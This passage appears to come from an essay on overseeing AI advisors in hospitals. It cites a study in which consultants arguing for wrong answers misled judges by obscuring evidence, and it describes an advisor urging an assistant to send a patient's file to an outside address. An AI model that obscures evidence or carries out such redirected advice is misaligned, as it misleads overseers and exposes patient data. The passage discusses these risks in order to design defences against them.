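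High-risk subjects therefore also need checks on the answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a judge heard either one consultant or two debaters arguing for opposing answers. When the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with the consultant than with the debaters. In the experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A second advisor on the same subject, appointed separately by the hospital, could point out evidence the first obscured, provided the two don't have the same faults.

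Even the bound on harm depends on how the listener uses the advice. An agent's token limits its own actions, but its advice takes effect through the listener's permissions. If the interaction advisor answers that a case is urgent and advises the assistant to send the patient's file to an outside address, the limit fails unless the assistant ignores that advice. The assistant should therefore let this advisor's answers change only the interaction warning on a prescription, and a program outside both models should enforce that rule.
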